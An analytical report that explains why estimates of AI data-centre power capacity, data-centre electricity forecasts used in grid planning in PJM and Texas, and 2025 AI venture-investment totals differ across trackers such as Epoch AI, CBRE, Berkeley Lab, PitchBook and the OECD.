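American data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators. The application lists the number and size of the generators, and often the planned buildings too. Owners have traditionally bought enough backup to cover peak demand, so adding up the generators' capacity gave a fair estimate of the site's power capacity. The largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup, so this total would underestimate their capacity. Permits also describe plans, which can change after the owner files them.

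Utility documents can distinguish the power a site receives from the power its operator has requested. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, cites a May 2025 document from the Memphis utility showing that xAI was receiving 150 MW from the grid at Colossus 1 and had requested another 150 MW. A site may also use less power than its approved connection allows. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, operators fill data centres gradually and often request a larger connection than they need at first.

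Company statements are the most direct evidence, but companies don't use words like "live" and "delivered" consistently. In September 2025, Crusoe announced that the two-building first phase at Abilene was "live". A satellite image from the same week showed construction equipment still at the second building, so Epoch AI counted only the first. A year later, Oracle said that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW, to its customer. Epoch AI took this to mean that the chips were ready to use, since Oracle supplies them. When Vantage gives a delivery date for Shackelford County, it means the day it hands an empty building to the tenant.

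Early in 2026, Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Epoch AI's researchers could see only about 350 MW of cooling in satellite images, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. SpaceX later described the site's chips in stages in a filing, and Epoch AI concluded that only the first stage had been running in January, with 239 MW of IT load. At a PUE of 1.4, that is about 335 MW in total, a third of Musk's figure. The site passed 1 GW around June. The filing is good evidence for the size of each stage, though Epoch AI still used satellite images to help date them.

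### How much of the world Epoch AI covers

Epoch AI launched its Frontier Data Centers Hub in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By September 2026 the dataset covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and it now covers 99 sites and 46%. Much of the growth in its total therefore comes from adding sites to the dataset, and readers who mistake this for growth in the world's capacity would greatly overestimate how fast companies are building.

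The 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT load and 20.4 GW of total power. If they hold 46% of the world's computing capacity, total power worldwide is about 44 GW, with a range of 26 to 68 GW based on the 90% interval for coverage (30 to 79%). These figures assume that the missing sites use as much power per unit of computing as the listed ones. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, whose older chips are less efficient, so the true total may be higher. Errors at individual sites matter less for the total, but a wrong assumption about overheads would affect the estimates for many sites in the same direction.

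### Brokers' surveys

Property brokers track data centres because they help landlords lease them. They measure space by its power supply, so a vacancy rate is the share of power capacity available to rent, as Channel Dive explains. CBRE, one of the largest brokers, surveys eight primary markets, including Northern Virginia, Atlanta and Dallas. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* puts their capacity in mid-2026 at 10,903 MW, a third more than a year earlier.

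These surveys are easy to misread. GlobeSt's *US data center capacity reaches record levels but more still needed* (2025) described 8,155 MW as the amount that data centres had produced in the previous six months, but that figure was the entire stock in mid-2025. CBRE's *Fast growing North American data center market set records in 2025* gives a total of 9,432 MW for the end of the year, so the second half added only about 1,300 MW.

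The broker JLL put North American data-centre capacity at 15.5 GW in mid-2025, according to CommercialSearch's *Data Center Industry Sets New Records*. That is nearly twice the figure from CBRE, another broker, for the same date, probably because JLL surveys more places.

The gap is wider for construction. GlobeSt's *North American data center vacancy to remain zero for several years* (2026) reported that JLL counted more than 35 GW being built around the end of 2025. CBRE (2026) counted 7.5 GW in mid-2026, up 24.8% from the end of 2025, which implies about 6 GW then. But 40% of JLL's total was for hyperscalers' own use, and 64% was in newer markets such as West Texas. If the hyperscaler share was the same in newer and older markets, removing both categories leaves 7.6 GW, so differences in coverage can explain nearly all of the sixfold gap.

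Estimates of "absorption", the capacity that customers take up, vary even more. CBRE reported 2.5 GW for 2025. Steele's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* gives JLL's figure for the first half of 2026 as 25 GW, which is more than JLL's entire inventory a year earlier. JLL is almost certainly counting leases on buildings that don't exist yet, which planners shouldn't treat as capacity in use.

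### Comparing the totals

451 Research, part of S&P Global, estimates the grid power needed by American data centres at 64.4 GW for the end of 2025, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). CBRE's worldwide survey found 16 GW in the 16 largest markets, according to World Property Journal's *Global AI Demand Drives Data Center Crunch, Construction Boom*.

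| Tracker | What it covers | AI only? | Date | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 99 large sites, mostly in the US | Yes | Late 2026 | 20.4 GW total, 15.7 GW IT |
| Stanford HAI | World, from chips sold | Yes | End of 2025 | 29.6 GW total |
| S&P Global | US hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining sites | No | End of 2025 | 64.4 GW of grid power |
| CBRE, in Data Center Frontier | Eight primary markets | No | Mid-2026 | 10.9 GW |
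| JLL, in CommercialSearch | North America | No | Mid-2025 | 15.5 GW |
| CBRE, in World Property Journal | 16 largest markets worldwide | No | Early 2026 | 16 GW |
| IEA | World | No | 2025 | 55 GW average use |

The IEA's figure is an average, calculated by spreading its estimate of annual global consumption, 485 terawatt-hours, evenly over the year. S&P Global's figure can't be an average, because American data centres drawing 64.4 GW all year would consume 564 terawatt-hours, more than the IEA's estimate for the whole world. S&P Global must be describing something closer to peak demand or capacity.

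S&P Global's total is six times CBRE's for the United States, mostly because it covers more sites. It covers the whole country and includes sites owned by hyperscalers and crypto miners, but excludes data centres that other companies run for themselves. It also counts only grid power, and several of the largest AI sites generate some of their own power, so subtracting Epoch AI's figure from S&P Global's would not give the capacity of ordinary data centres.

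Epoch AI's total covers less than half of the world's AI capacity, but it is almost a year more recent than Stanford HAI's. Stanford HAI's total is also based on chips sold, some of which did not yet have a building to house them.

Some of the disagreement is simply error. In June 2025, 451 Research forecast that American data centres would need 58 GW by the end of that year. By September it had raised the forecast to 61.8 GW (S&P Global, 2025), and after the year ended it estimated the figure at 64.4 GW. The first forecast, made only six months ahead, was 10% too low.

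### Why counting buildings misleads

The AI Index reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Stanford HAI warns in the report that such counts ignore size, computing capacity and use. But its web summary, *Research and Development*, puts the number under a heading about American leadership in "AI data centers", although most of the 5,427 are not AI data centres.

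Ranking countries by their number of data centres can be a badly wrong guide to their AI computing power. The same list has 449 data centres in China, fewer than in Germany (529) or the United Kingdom (523), though China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. The United States has 12 times as many data centres as China but about seven times as much AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's estimate of where chips have gone.

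It isn't clear what counts as a single data centre. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are within about 10 km of each other. It therefore counts Abilene's eight buildings and the 18 in use at New Carlisle as two data centres, while a count of buildings would give 26. The number of data centres is also a poor measure of capacity, since a country that closed ten 5 MW sites and opened one 1,000 MW campus would have nine fewer data centres but 950 MW more capacity.

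### Corrections to named sites

On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI reported that the Abilene campus already had 0.6 GW operating and would be complete in the third quarter. It had counted four buildings that looked finished from above. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matched only two buildings. Epoch AI then halved its estimate to 0.3 GW and moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November.

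The dataset can also be slow to reflect announced increases in capacity. Oracle announced its 618 MW on 10 September, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log of changes, shows the site at 421 MW until 28 October. The log separates construction progress from revisions, which helps users tell whether a site has grown or its figure has been corrected. It listed this increase as a revision, although most of it was new capacity.

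Epoch AI's launch article in November 2025 also forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of total power. The last column below is based on Epoch's later records of IT load, converted to total power using the ratio between the two (PUE) that Epoch assumes for each kind of owner, or Abilene's own ratio for that site.

| Site | Forecast to pass 1 GW | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 |
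| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | By June 2026 |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | Not yet |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Not yet, at about 0.8 GW |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | November 2026 |

All five were late, by a median of about four months. Epoch AI finds that the power of the largest single site doubles every ten months, and at that rate a four-month delay makes a forecast for a given date about a third too high. Longer-range forecasts have slipped further. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was due to be complete by September 2027, and Epoch AI now expects the second quarter of 2028. The forecast of computing capacity for Colossus 2 has been more accurate. Epoch AI predicted 1.4 million H100-equivalents during 2026, and the site now has 1.475 million.

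Part of Prometheus's shortfall comes from a change in what Epoch AI counts. In April 2026, an industry expert explained that five buildings on the site didn't hold Meta's AI chips and that a sixth, a tent, wasn't for AI. Epoch AI removed all six from its count and lowered its projection of the site's capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

Other corrections concerned the chips in a data centre rather than the building. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's data centre at Wuhu, in eastern China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. The analysts had assumed that the site held only Huawei's 910C chips, but now thought it held a mixture, including many of Nvidia's slower H20s. A week earlier, they had cut the projection for a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by 39% after deciding that some of its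 chips would be an older Nvidia model. Both changes matter for comparing countries' computing power, though not for planning electricity grids.

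## Electricity estimates and power-grid planning

Grid planners need two figures for data centres. The most power they might draw at once, measured in gigawatts, determines how many power stations and transmission lines a region needs. The electricity they use over a year, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), determines how much fuel the power stations burn. Converting one figure into the other requires an assumption that can change the result by tens of gigawatts.

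### Capacity and annual use

A data centre that draws one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. Most draw less than their capacity most of the time, so the conversion also needs a load factor, which is the average power divided by the capacity:

annual use in TWh = capacity in GW × 8.76 × load factor

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's study, projects that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 74 GW on average. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use, on average, about half of the grid capacity they request, but say that the true share is not well documented. Under their assumption, the projected use would require 148 GW of grid connections, compared with only 106 GW if data centres used 70% of what they request. The 42 GW difference is about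 half the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid.

The load factor also helps explain the gap between Berkeley Lab's figures and S&P Global's 64.4 GW of grid power for the end of 2025. Berkeley Lab's growth rates imply that American data centres used about 234 TWh that year, an average of 27 GW, or 41% of S&P Global's figure. Part of the gap comes from cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out.

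### Counting machines

Berkeley Lab estimates electricity use from the bottom up. It takes market researchers' figures for shipments of servers and AI chips and assumes a working life (five years for AI servers) to estimate how many are in operation. It then multiplies the number of each type by its average power, adds storage and networking equipment, and multiplies the total by a factor that accounts for cooling and power losses.

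A server's average power depends on how busy it is and how much it draws when idle. Suppose an AI server with a maximum of 10 kW draws 8 kW when working and 2 kW when idle. If it works 20% of the time, its average is 8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.2 kW. If it instead works 30% of the time and draws 3 kW when idle, the average is 4.5 kW, or 41% more. Berkeley Lab has little measured data on servers that answer users' requests, so it considers both sets of assumptions plausible for them.

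This method can't count a data centre that exists only as a proposal, but errors in the shipment data carry over into its estimates. Market researchers often estimate chip numbers from revenue and prices, much as Epoch AI does, and they don't always know where the chips go. Berkeley Lab's main case assumes that all of the world's custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, end up in the United States, which certainly overstates the US share.

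The IEA uses a similar method. Near-term server shipments are one of its key inputs, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*.

### Asking the utilities

The top-down method starts with the electricity that utilities supply or expect to supply. PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) describes how each year PJM asks utilities in July about large new customers, receives their answers by early September, reviews them in the autumn and publishes its forecast in January.

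In May 2026, PJM (2026) compared its forecast of large new loads, mostly data centres, with the demand that utilities recorded in July 2025. In the four zones with figures for both, the forecast was 7,566 MW and the actual peak was 8,167 MW, 8% higher. Nearly all of the error came from Dominion's zone in Virginia, where demand was 12% above the forecast. This is evidence against the common suspicion that utilities always exaggerate, but PJM made the forecast only six months ahead, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2030.

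Utility records locate electricity demand better than shipment data do, but they are worse at showing what the electricity is used for. They don't separate AI from other computing, and a small data centre may not appear as a large load.

### Projections to 2030

*Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body with close links to utilities, gives a range of scenarios for the United States. The table compares them with the other main projections. The EPRI range and the IEA's US figure are as reported by Smith and colleagues.

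| Source | Area | Recent use | Use in 2030 | Range for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | United States | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh | 521–843 TWh |
| EPRI, 2026 | United States | 4–5% of all electricity | – | About 390–800 TWh |
| IEA, 2025 edition | United States | – | About 430 TWh | – |
| IEA, 2026 edition | World | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh | – |

For 2028, Berkeley Lab's main case is 464 TWh. To show what drives its range for 2030, it changes a few assumptions at a time:

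| Change in assumption | Effect on use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI servers answering users are busier and use more power when idle | +21% |
| 15% fewer AI chips | −11% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | −9% |
| 15% more custom AI chips | +2% |

The first change would raise electricity use without requiring larger grid connections, because the number of servers stays the same. A planner who increased the 148 GW in proportion to electricity use would add about 30 GW that isn't needed.

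Berkeley Lab calculates its full range by setting all its assumptions to their low values or all to their high values (with slightly wider limits for two of them), so the range isn't a 90% interval. It looks wide, because the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But the lab varies chip shipments by only 15%, although market researchers had cut some forecasts of 2030 shipments by as much as half since the lab's previous report. Part of that cut comes from a change of unit, because the newer forecasts count fewer but larger chips.

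The IEA's projection for the United States falls well outside Berkeley Lab's range, even though the two use similar methods. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments. Anyone planning for 2030 should therefore treat 521 TWh as the low end of one model's range and allow for lower electricity use.

Physical limits may matter as much as chip orders. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips among the bottlenecks that could slow construction. Berkeley Lab doesn't model changes in grid power or supply chains.

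### How the estimates changed

In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* still gave Berkeley Lab's earlier estimate of 176 TWh for 2023. In the lab's new edition, use grew 14% between 2023 and 2024, to 192 TWh, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023. The lab cut its estimate mainly because reported shipments of AI chips were lower and it found that servers answering users are less busy than it had thought. A change of scope can't explain the cut, since both editions exclude cryptocurrency and the new one adds custom AI chips, which should have raised the figure.

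Berkeley Lab's projection of data-centre electricity use in 2028 has barely changed. Its 2024 edition gave a range of 6.7 to 12% of American electricity, with an upper end of 580 TWh, according to RTO Insider's *Berkeley Lab*. That implies a lower end of about 325 TWh, so the new figure of 464 TWh is close to the middle of the range. The IEA's projection for the world in 2030 rose from 945 TWh in its 2025 edition to 950 TWh in its 2026 edition. EPRI, by contrast, raised its range for 2030 by 60% because companies were building faster.

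A change of scope explains an apparent fall in the IEA's older figures. In early 2024, the agency estimated that data centres worldwide used about 460 TWh of electricity in 2022, including cryptocurrency mining. Its next major report gave about 415 TWh for 2024, excluding cryptocurrency.

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions before. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used about 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy could use half of it within a decade. Researchers at Berkeley Lab found that the estimate of internet use was about eight times too high. The lab itself later underestimated demand. According to *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, an annotated comparison, the lab projected in 2016 that data-centre demand would stay flat. By 2024, it estimated that demand had tripled in a decade.

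### Requests for power that may never be used

Utilities' forecasts of future demand depend on requests from developers, and one project can produce several requests. Suppose a developer wants to build a 500 MW data centre wherever it can get power soonest. It asks three utilities, and the requests add up to 1,500 MW. If the utilities belong to different grids, no single grid operator sees all three requests. Demand can also be counted twice when two developers competing to house the same AI company each request power for it.

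In Texas, a company needed only to fill out a form to join the queue for a grid connection, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires large customers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, but this won't reveal duplicate requests in other states.

Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that grid-connection requests under study in Texas nearly tripled in 11 months, from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW. By late July 2026, the total was about 498 GW, more than three times the grid capacity that Berkeley Lab's projection implies for all US data centres in 2030. Some of the Texas requests are for factories or cryptocurrency mines, and some are for later years, but most of the proposed data centres can't be built by 2030 unless the chip forecasts are badly wrong.

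PJM discounts requests in several steps. Slides from PJM (2026) show that it separates firm projects from the rest, assumes that a data centre takes at least 36 months to reach full demand, and counts only 70% of its final capacity unless there is evidence for more. Without such evidence, PJM would count a 1,000 MW request as 700 MW. If demand grows evenly over 36 months, the forecast for one year after opening would be about 233 MW.

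PJM also checks whether its economic forecast already includes some of the growth that utilities report separately, which would count that growth twice, and it compares its total with national projections. In its 2025 review, PJM expected data-centre demand in its region to grow by up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030. In Berkeley Lab's main case, average data-centre demand grows by 47 GW nationwide, so PJM's region would account for nearly two-thirds of the growth, leaving 17 GW for the rest of the country, including Texas. PJM's figure is for peak demand, which exceeds the average, but the comparison still suggests that PJM's figure is too high or Berkeley Lab's is too low.

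PJM's January 2026 forecast, made after better vetting, cut expected peak demand by 2,564 MW for 2026, 4,414 MW for 2028 and 1,630 MW for 2031, according to POWER Magazine. The cuts were at most 2.6%, and large loads were not the only cause. For 2026, the American Public Power Association attributes a reduction of 0.7% to large loads, 0.5% to the economy and 0.1% to electric vehicles. But PJM raised its forecast of peak demand growth over the next decade to 3.6% a year, from 3.1% in the previous edition.

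### A Texas forecast that nobody trusted

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had to make a much larger correction. In April 2026 it published a preliminary forecast that peak demand would reach 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, compared with a record of 85.5 GW. Data centres made up over 235 GW of the 2032 figure, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?*. The forecast counted contracted demand and also "officer letters", in which a utility's officer vouches for demand that isn't yet under contract. ERCOT said at the time that it expected actual growth to be lower. The forecast for 2026 was up to 112 GW, which ERCOT had already adjusted to between 90 and 98 GW, according to the Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026).

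ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state's utility regulator two remedies. One was to scale down new requests to match the share of earlier projects that had started drawing power by their expected date. If 30 of 100 promised gigawatts had come online on time, planners would count 30% of new requests. This method uses real outcomes, but it treats a project that is four months late the same as one that will never be built.

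The other remedy, which ERCOT recommended and the regulator chose, was to count only mature projects from a new joint study called Batch Zero. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) gives the preliminary screening results.

| Status on 28 July 2026 | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load, which gets all the power it requested | 150 | 65 GW |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 GW |
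| Eligible for whatever share the grid can serve | 127 | 114 GW |
| Excluded, no technical model submitted | 47 | 20 GW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |

The screening excluded 59% of the requested power, but the roughly 205 GW that remained was about twice what ERCOT had expected in June. The choice of category therefore matters more than the screening itself. Adding the 65 GW of base load to the record peak gives about 150 GW, roughly 40% of the April forecast for 2032. Adding everything eligible gives 290 GW. (Both sums ignore other growth and assume that none of the new sites are already running.)

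Because the forecast was unusable and new figures wouldn't be ready until August, the regulator let ERCOT skip its 2026 regional transmission plan and its May report on whether Texas would have enough generating capacity (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT expects Batch Zero to produce results comparable to the transmission plan's. But skipping the May report deprived generating companies of a regular public guide to how much capacity the state would need.

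On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to verify data-centre requests before advancing them. Developers had to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on local communities or risk losing access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centres and aimed to finish by December. Officials warned that the pause could also affect the long-term forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Some of that demand may be speculative, so the cost could be lower.

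The Texas figures also feed into national ones. ERCOT (2026) used a placeholder in a preliminary submission to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's annual assessment, combining its basic forecast with the previous year's adjusted figure for large customers. Berkeley Lab relies on the 2025 edition of that assessment for its estimate that data centres will use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030, which implies a national total of 5,500 TWh. If speculative requests had inflated that total and the true figure were 5,000 TWh, the share would be 13%, even with the same estimate for data centres.

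### From a forecast to customers' bills

PJM's forecast has a more direct effect on bills. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year, and customers ultimately bear the cost. When PJM forecasts higher demand, it tries to buy more capacity, which tends to raise the price of all the capacity it buys.

The January 2026 revision lowered expected peak demand for 2027 by about 4 GW and reduced the projected reserve shortfall to about 2.6 GW, according to PA Environment Daily (2026). Under the old forecast, the shortfall would have been about 6.6 GW. The 4.4 GW cut to the 2028 forecast applied to the auction then planned for July 2026.

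If a forecast that is too high raised the auction price by $10 per megawatt per day, and PJM bought 150,000 MW, customers would pay about $550 million more over the year. But recent PJM auctions have had a price cap, so customers would pay nothing extra if supply were so short that the price would reach the cap even with a lower forecast.

### Why planners might still use a high forecast

Overestimating demand raises bills, but underestimating it can leave a region without enough power, and planners may not have time to correct the error. ERCOT says that large customers can now build faster than it can study and approve transmission lines. Actual demand is also growing. In August 2026, average demand in Texas's busiest week was 10% higher than in any week of the previous summer, partly because of hot weather, according to Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* (2026).

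Growth can also absorb a moderate surplus. PJM expects peak demand to rise by about 5.6 GW in the first year of its forecast, so 4.4 GW of extra generating capacity would be surplus for about nine months. If that growth never happens, the surplus would last much longer. A transmission line built to a particular site is also much harder to reuse than generating capacity. A $500 million line to a campus that never opens would cost each of a utility's million customers $500, before interest, unless the developer had agreed to pay.

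Planners can use different forecasts for different decisions. Studying routes and applying for permits costs little compared with building, so a high forecast is reasonable for that work. They can wait to build until developers commit money. Batch Zero would apply part of this approach in Texas, because it is meant to tell each project how much power it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032 and what financial security it must provide.

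## Venture investment in AI: why the totals for one year differ

Published totals for venture investment in AI in 2025 range from $211 billion to $345 billion, even though this investment should be easier to count than chips or electricity because companies usually announce the money they raise.

According to TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026), Crunchbase's annual report with the conference organiser HumanX gives the lowest total, $211 billion, or about half of all venture funding. CB Insights' *State of AI* (2026) gives $225.8 billion, which is 48% of the venture total in CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026). The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses Preqin's data and gives $258.7 billion, or 61% of all venture investment. Stanford HAI uses Quid's data and gives $344.7 billion, but its figure covers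 private investment, which is a wider category than venture investment.

News reports also quoted a figure of $270 billion from BestBrokers, a website for traders. The Guardian Nigeria's *AI startups get 53 per cent from 2025 venture capital investment* lists PitchBook, CB Insights and a firm called LIQUiDITY as BestBrokers' sources, but the $270 billion is PitchBook's figure. BestBrokers put AI at 52.7% of $512.6 billion in venture investment, and GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments* reports the same share and total from PitchBook's first count for 2025.

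PitchBook's second, lower total, in *AI VC Trends* (Zabelin, 2026), is $243.9 billion from 7,176 deals. *Venture Monitor*, by PitchBook analysts Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026), gives $222.1 billion for American companies alone, using the broader of the firm's two definitions of AI.

| Data | AI total, 2025 | To US companies | All venture investment | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quid (Stanford HAI) | $344.7 billion | $285.9 billion | – | – |
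| PitchBook, broad | $270 billion | $222.1 billion | $512.6 billion | 53% |
| Preqin (OECD) | $258.7 billion | $194 billion | $427.1 billion | 61% |
| PitchBook, narrow | $243.9 billion | – | – | – |
| CB Insights | $225.8 billion | – | $469.3 billion | 48% |
| Crunchbase | $211 billion | $166 billion | About $420 billion | 50% |

Most of the difference between the totals comes from the figures for American companies, which range from $166 billion to $286 billion among trackers that report them separately. Subtracting each tracker's American figure from its total leaves $45 billion to $65 billion for the rest of the world.

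### Which companies count as AI

Whether a company's funding counts as AI investment can depend on the database. OpenAI, which announced on 31 March 2025 that it was raising $40 billion, is clearly an AI company, and a deal of that size is hard to miss. Smaller companies are harder to classify. If a start-up sells crop insurance and uses machine learning to set its prices, one database might count its funding as AI investment while another might not.

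The OECD starts with Preqin's own categories and then searches each company's description for keywords. According to *Preqin data*, the keywords include "machine learning", "predictive analytics" and "autonomous vehicles". An insurer or a maker of self-driving lorries would qualify if its description mentioned any of them.

PitchBook's two totals differ because it chooses the companies in two ways. It fills its broad category using keyword tags, and a company can have several. For the narrow category, analysts pick companies whose main business is AI. *Understanding Analyst-Curated Verticals* gives the example of Huel, which sells meal supplements online. Huel has an e-commerce tag, but the analysts list it only under food technology. They would probably leave the crop insurer out of the narrow AI category for the same reason.

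The two totals are easy to mix up. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a briefing from the Japanese bank MUFG, shows AI's share of venture investment as 53%, which is based on the broad category, and total AI investment as $244 billion, which is based on the narrow one. A reader who divided that total by that share would get $460 billion for all venture investment, $52 billion less than PitchBook's figure.

The OECD's method seems to capture more small companies than Crunchbase's or CB Insights'. Deals of over $100 million made up 73% of AI investment in the OECD's data, 77% in Crunchbase's and 79% in CB Insights'. Smaller deals therefore totalled about $70 billion in the OECD's data, compared with $49 billion in Crunchbase's and $47 billion in CB Insights'.

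The choice of companies also affects the trend:

| Year | Stanford HAI, world | OECD, world | PitchBook, broad, US only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145.4 billion | $257.3 billion | $109.4 billion |
| 2023 | $104.3 billion | $123.6 billion | $66.2 billion |
| 2025 | $344.7 billion | $258.7 billion | $222.1 billion |

The OECD's count shows that AI investment in 2025 had only just returned to its 2021 peak, while the other two show that it had at least doubled. One likely reason is that the OECD includes many companies that investors favoured before ChatGPT. Between 2012 and 2022, AI companies in transport and self-driving vehicles attracted $147.4 billion, more than those in any other industry.

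### Which deals count

Once a database has classified the company, it has to decide whether the deal qualifies.

| Data | Deals included | Deals excluded or counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Venture deals, including those by companies' venture arms | Mergers, add-on acquisitions, sales of existing shares |
| Stanford HAI, private investment | Venture, private equity and similar funding of companies that have raised over $1.5 million since 2013 | Acquisitions, minority stakes, public offerings |
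| PitchBook, US report | Equity from outside investors, including deals that are partly debt | Money from start-up accelerator programmes, pure debt |
| CB Insights | Equity deals | Debt |

Stanford HAI's minimum deal size makes little difference to the total. A thousand excluded deals of $1 million each would add $1 billion, or 0.3%. Undisclosed amounts probably don't matter much either. Quid's data for 2025 include 324 deals of unknown size, which would add $1.6 billion if each were worth $5 million, the median in the OECD's data.

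Counting debt can change the totals much more. In January 2026, CB Insights' *AI of the tiger* (2026) reported that xAI had raised $20 billion, of which only $7.5 billion was equity. A database that counts the whole deal would record nearly three times as much as one that counts only the equity. The date is also uncertain, because CB Insights had already listed a $7.5 billion xAI round in October 2025. If this was the same money, it could appear in the totals for both years.

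Investment totals can depend heavily on how deals are labelled. CB Insights records $41 billion for OpenAI in 2025, but labels one $8.3 billion payment "private equity" and another of $22.5 billion "corporate minority". An analyst who counted only the rounds labelled as venture capital would leave out three-quarters of OpenAI's funding.

Stanford HAI's separate category for minority stakes has a similar problem. Our World in Data defines a minority stake as less than 50% of a company's shares, which would also cover most ordinary venture rounds. Quid must be counting most of these rounds as private investment, however, because minority stakes and public offerings together came to only $22.6 billion in 2025.

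### How a few large rounds move the total

Four deals made up 30% of PitchBook's narrow total: $40 billion for OpenAI; $14 billion, presumably Meta's investment in the data company Scale AI; $13 billion for Anthropic; and $6.2 billion for Project Prometheus, a start-up co-founded by Jeff Bezos. The five largest deals in the OECD's data add up to nearly $63 billion, less than the first three of PitchBook's, so the OECD's data must leave out at least one of those three or record it at a lower value.

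OpenAI's round also shows that totals can change when investors pay in instalments. In mid-2025, CB Insights put AI funding for the first half of the year at $116.1 billion, according to Free Writings' *AI investment reaches all time highs* (2025). CB Insights' year-end figures imply only about $91 billion for the same period. The firm had apparently first counted all $40 billion of OpenAI's round in the first quarter and later spread it over the year. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Funding on Track to Double 2024’s Record Total of $108B* lists an $8.3 billion payment in the third quarter, and CB Insights dates SoftBank's $22.5 billion payment to October. That leaves about $10 billion for the first half. Moving the other $30 billion to later quarters would have lowered the half-year total by more than the $25 billion drop, so CB Insights had probably also added some late-reported deals.

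PitchBook seems to have counted the round as a single deal. It recorded 11 American rounds of $1 billion or more in the fourth quarter, worth $37.4 billion in total. The largest was a $15 billion investment in Anthropic. Together, that investment and SoftBank's $22.5 billion would come to $37.5 billion, more than the total for all 11 rounds.

Instalments within one year don't change the annual total, but the total does depend on which year a payment is counted in. Stanford and colleagues count Anthropic's $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia in the fourth quarter of 2025. Zabelin, also at PitchBook, names Project Prometheus's $6.2 billion as the quarter's largest disclosed deal, so the narrow total must leave out the $15 billion, possibly because the investors had announced the money but not yet paid it.

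Together, such decisions could shift an annual total by about $60 billion. Of this, $31 billion depends on how an analyst labels the later OpenAI payments, $15 billion on when the Anthropic deal counts, and $14 billion on whether Meta's stake qualifies. The combined shift is as large as the gap between Crunchbase's total and PitchBook's broad one, though the actual gap may have other causes.

Payment in cloud credits adds another uncertainty. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI developer, with $2 billion in cash and $3 billion in credits for computing that the developer will use over three years. A database could record $5 billion at once, $2 billion in cash only, or $3 billion in the first year and $1 billion in each of the next two. The published rules of PitchBook and the OECD don't mention credits. The headline amount also doesn't show how much the developer can spend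 on salaries or another supplier's chips.

Large rounds also make errors in the published shares easy to spot. Stanford and colleagues write that 0.05% of American venture deals received half the money invested in 2025. That would mean about seven deals raised $170 billion, but the seven largest can't have raised much more than $100 billion in total. The intended figure was probably 0.5%, or about 74 deals.

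### How far the totals can be reconciled

Comparing each database's AI total with its total for all venture investment helps to show why the AI totals differ. If two databases contained the same deals but classified companies differently, their AI totals would differ but their overall totals would match.

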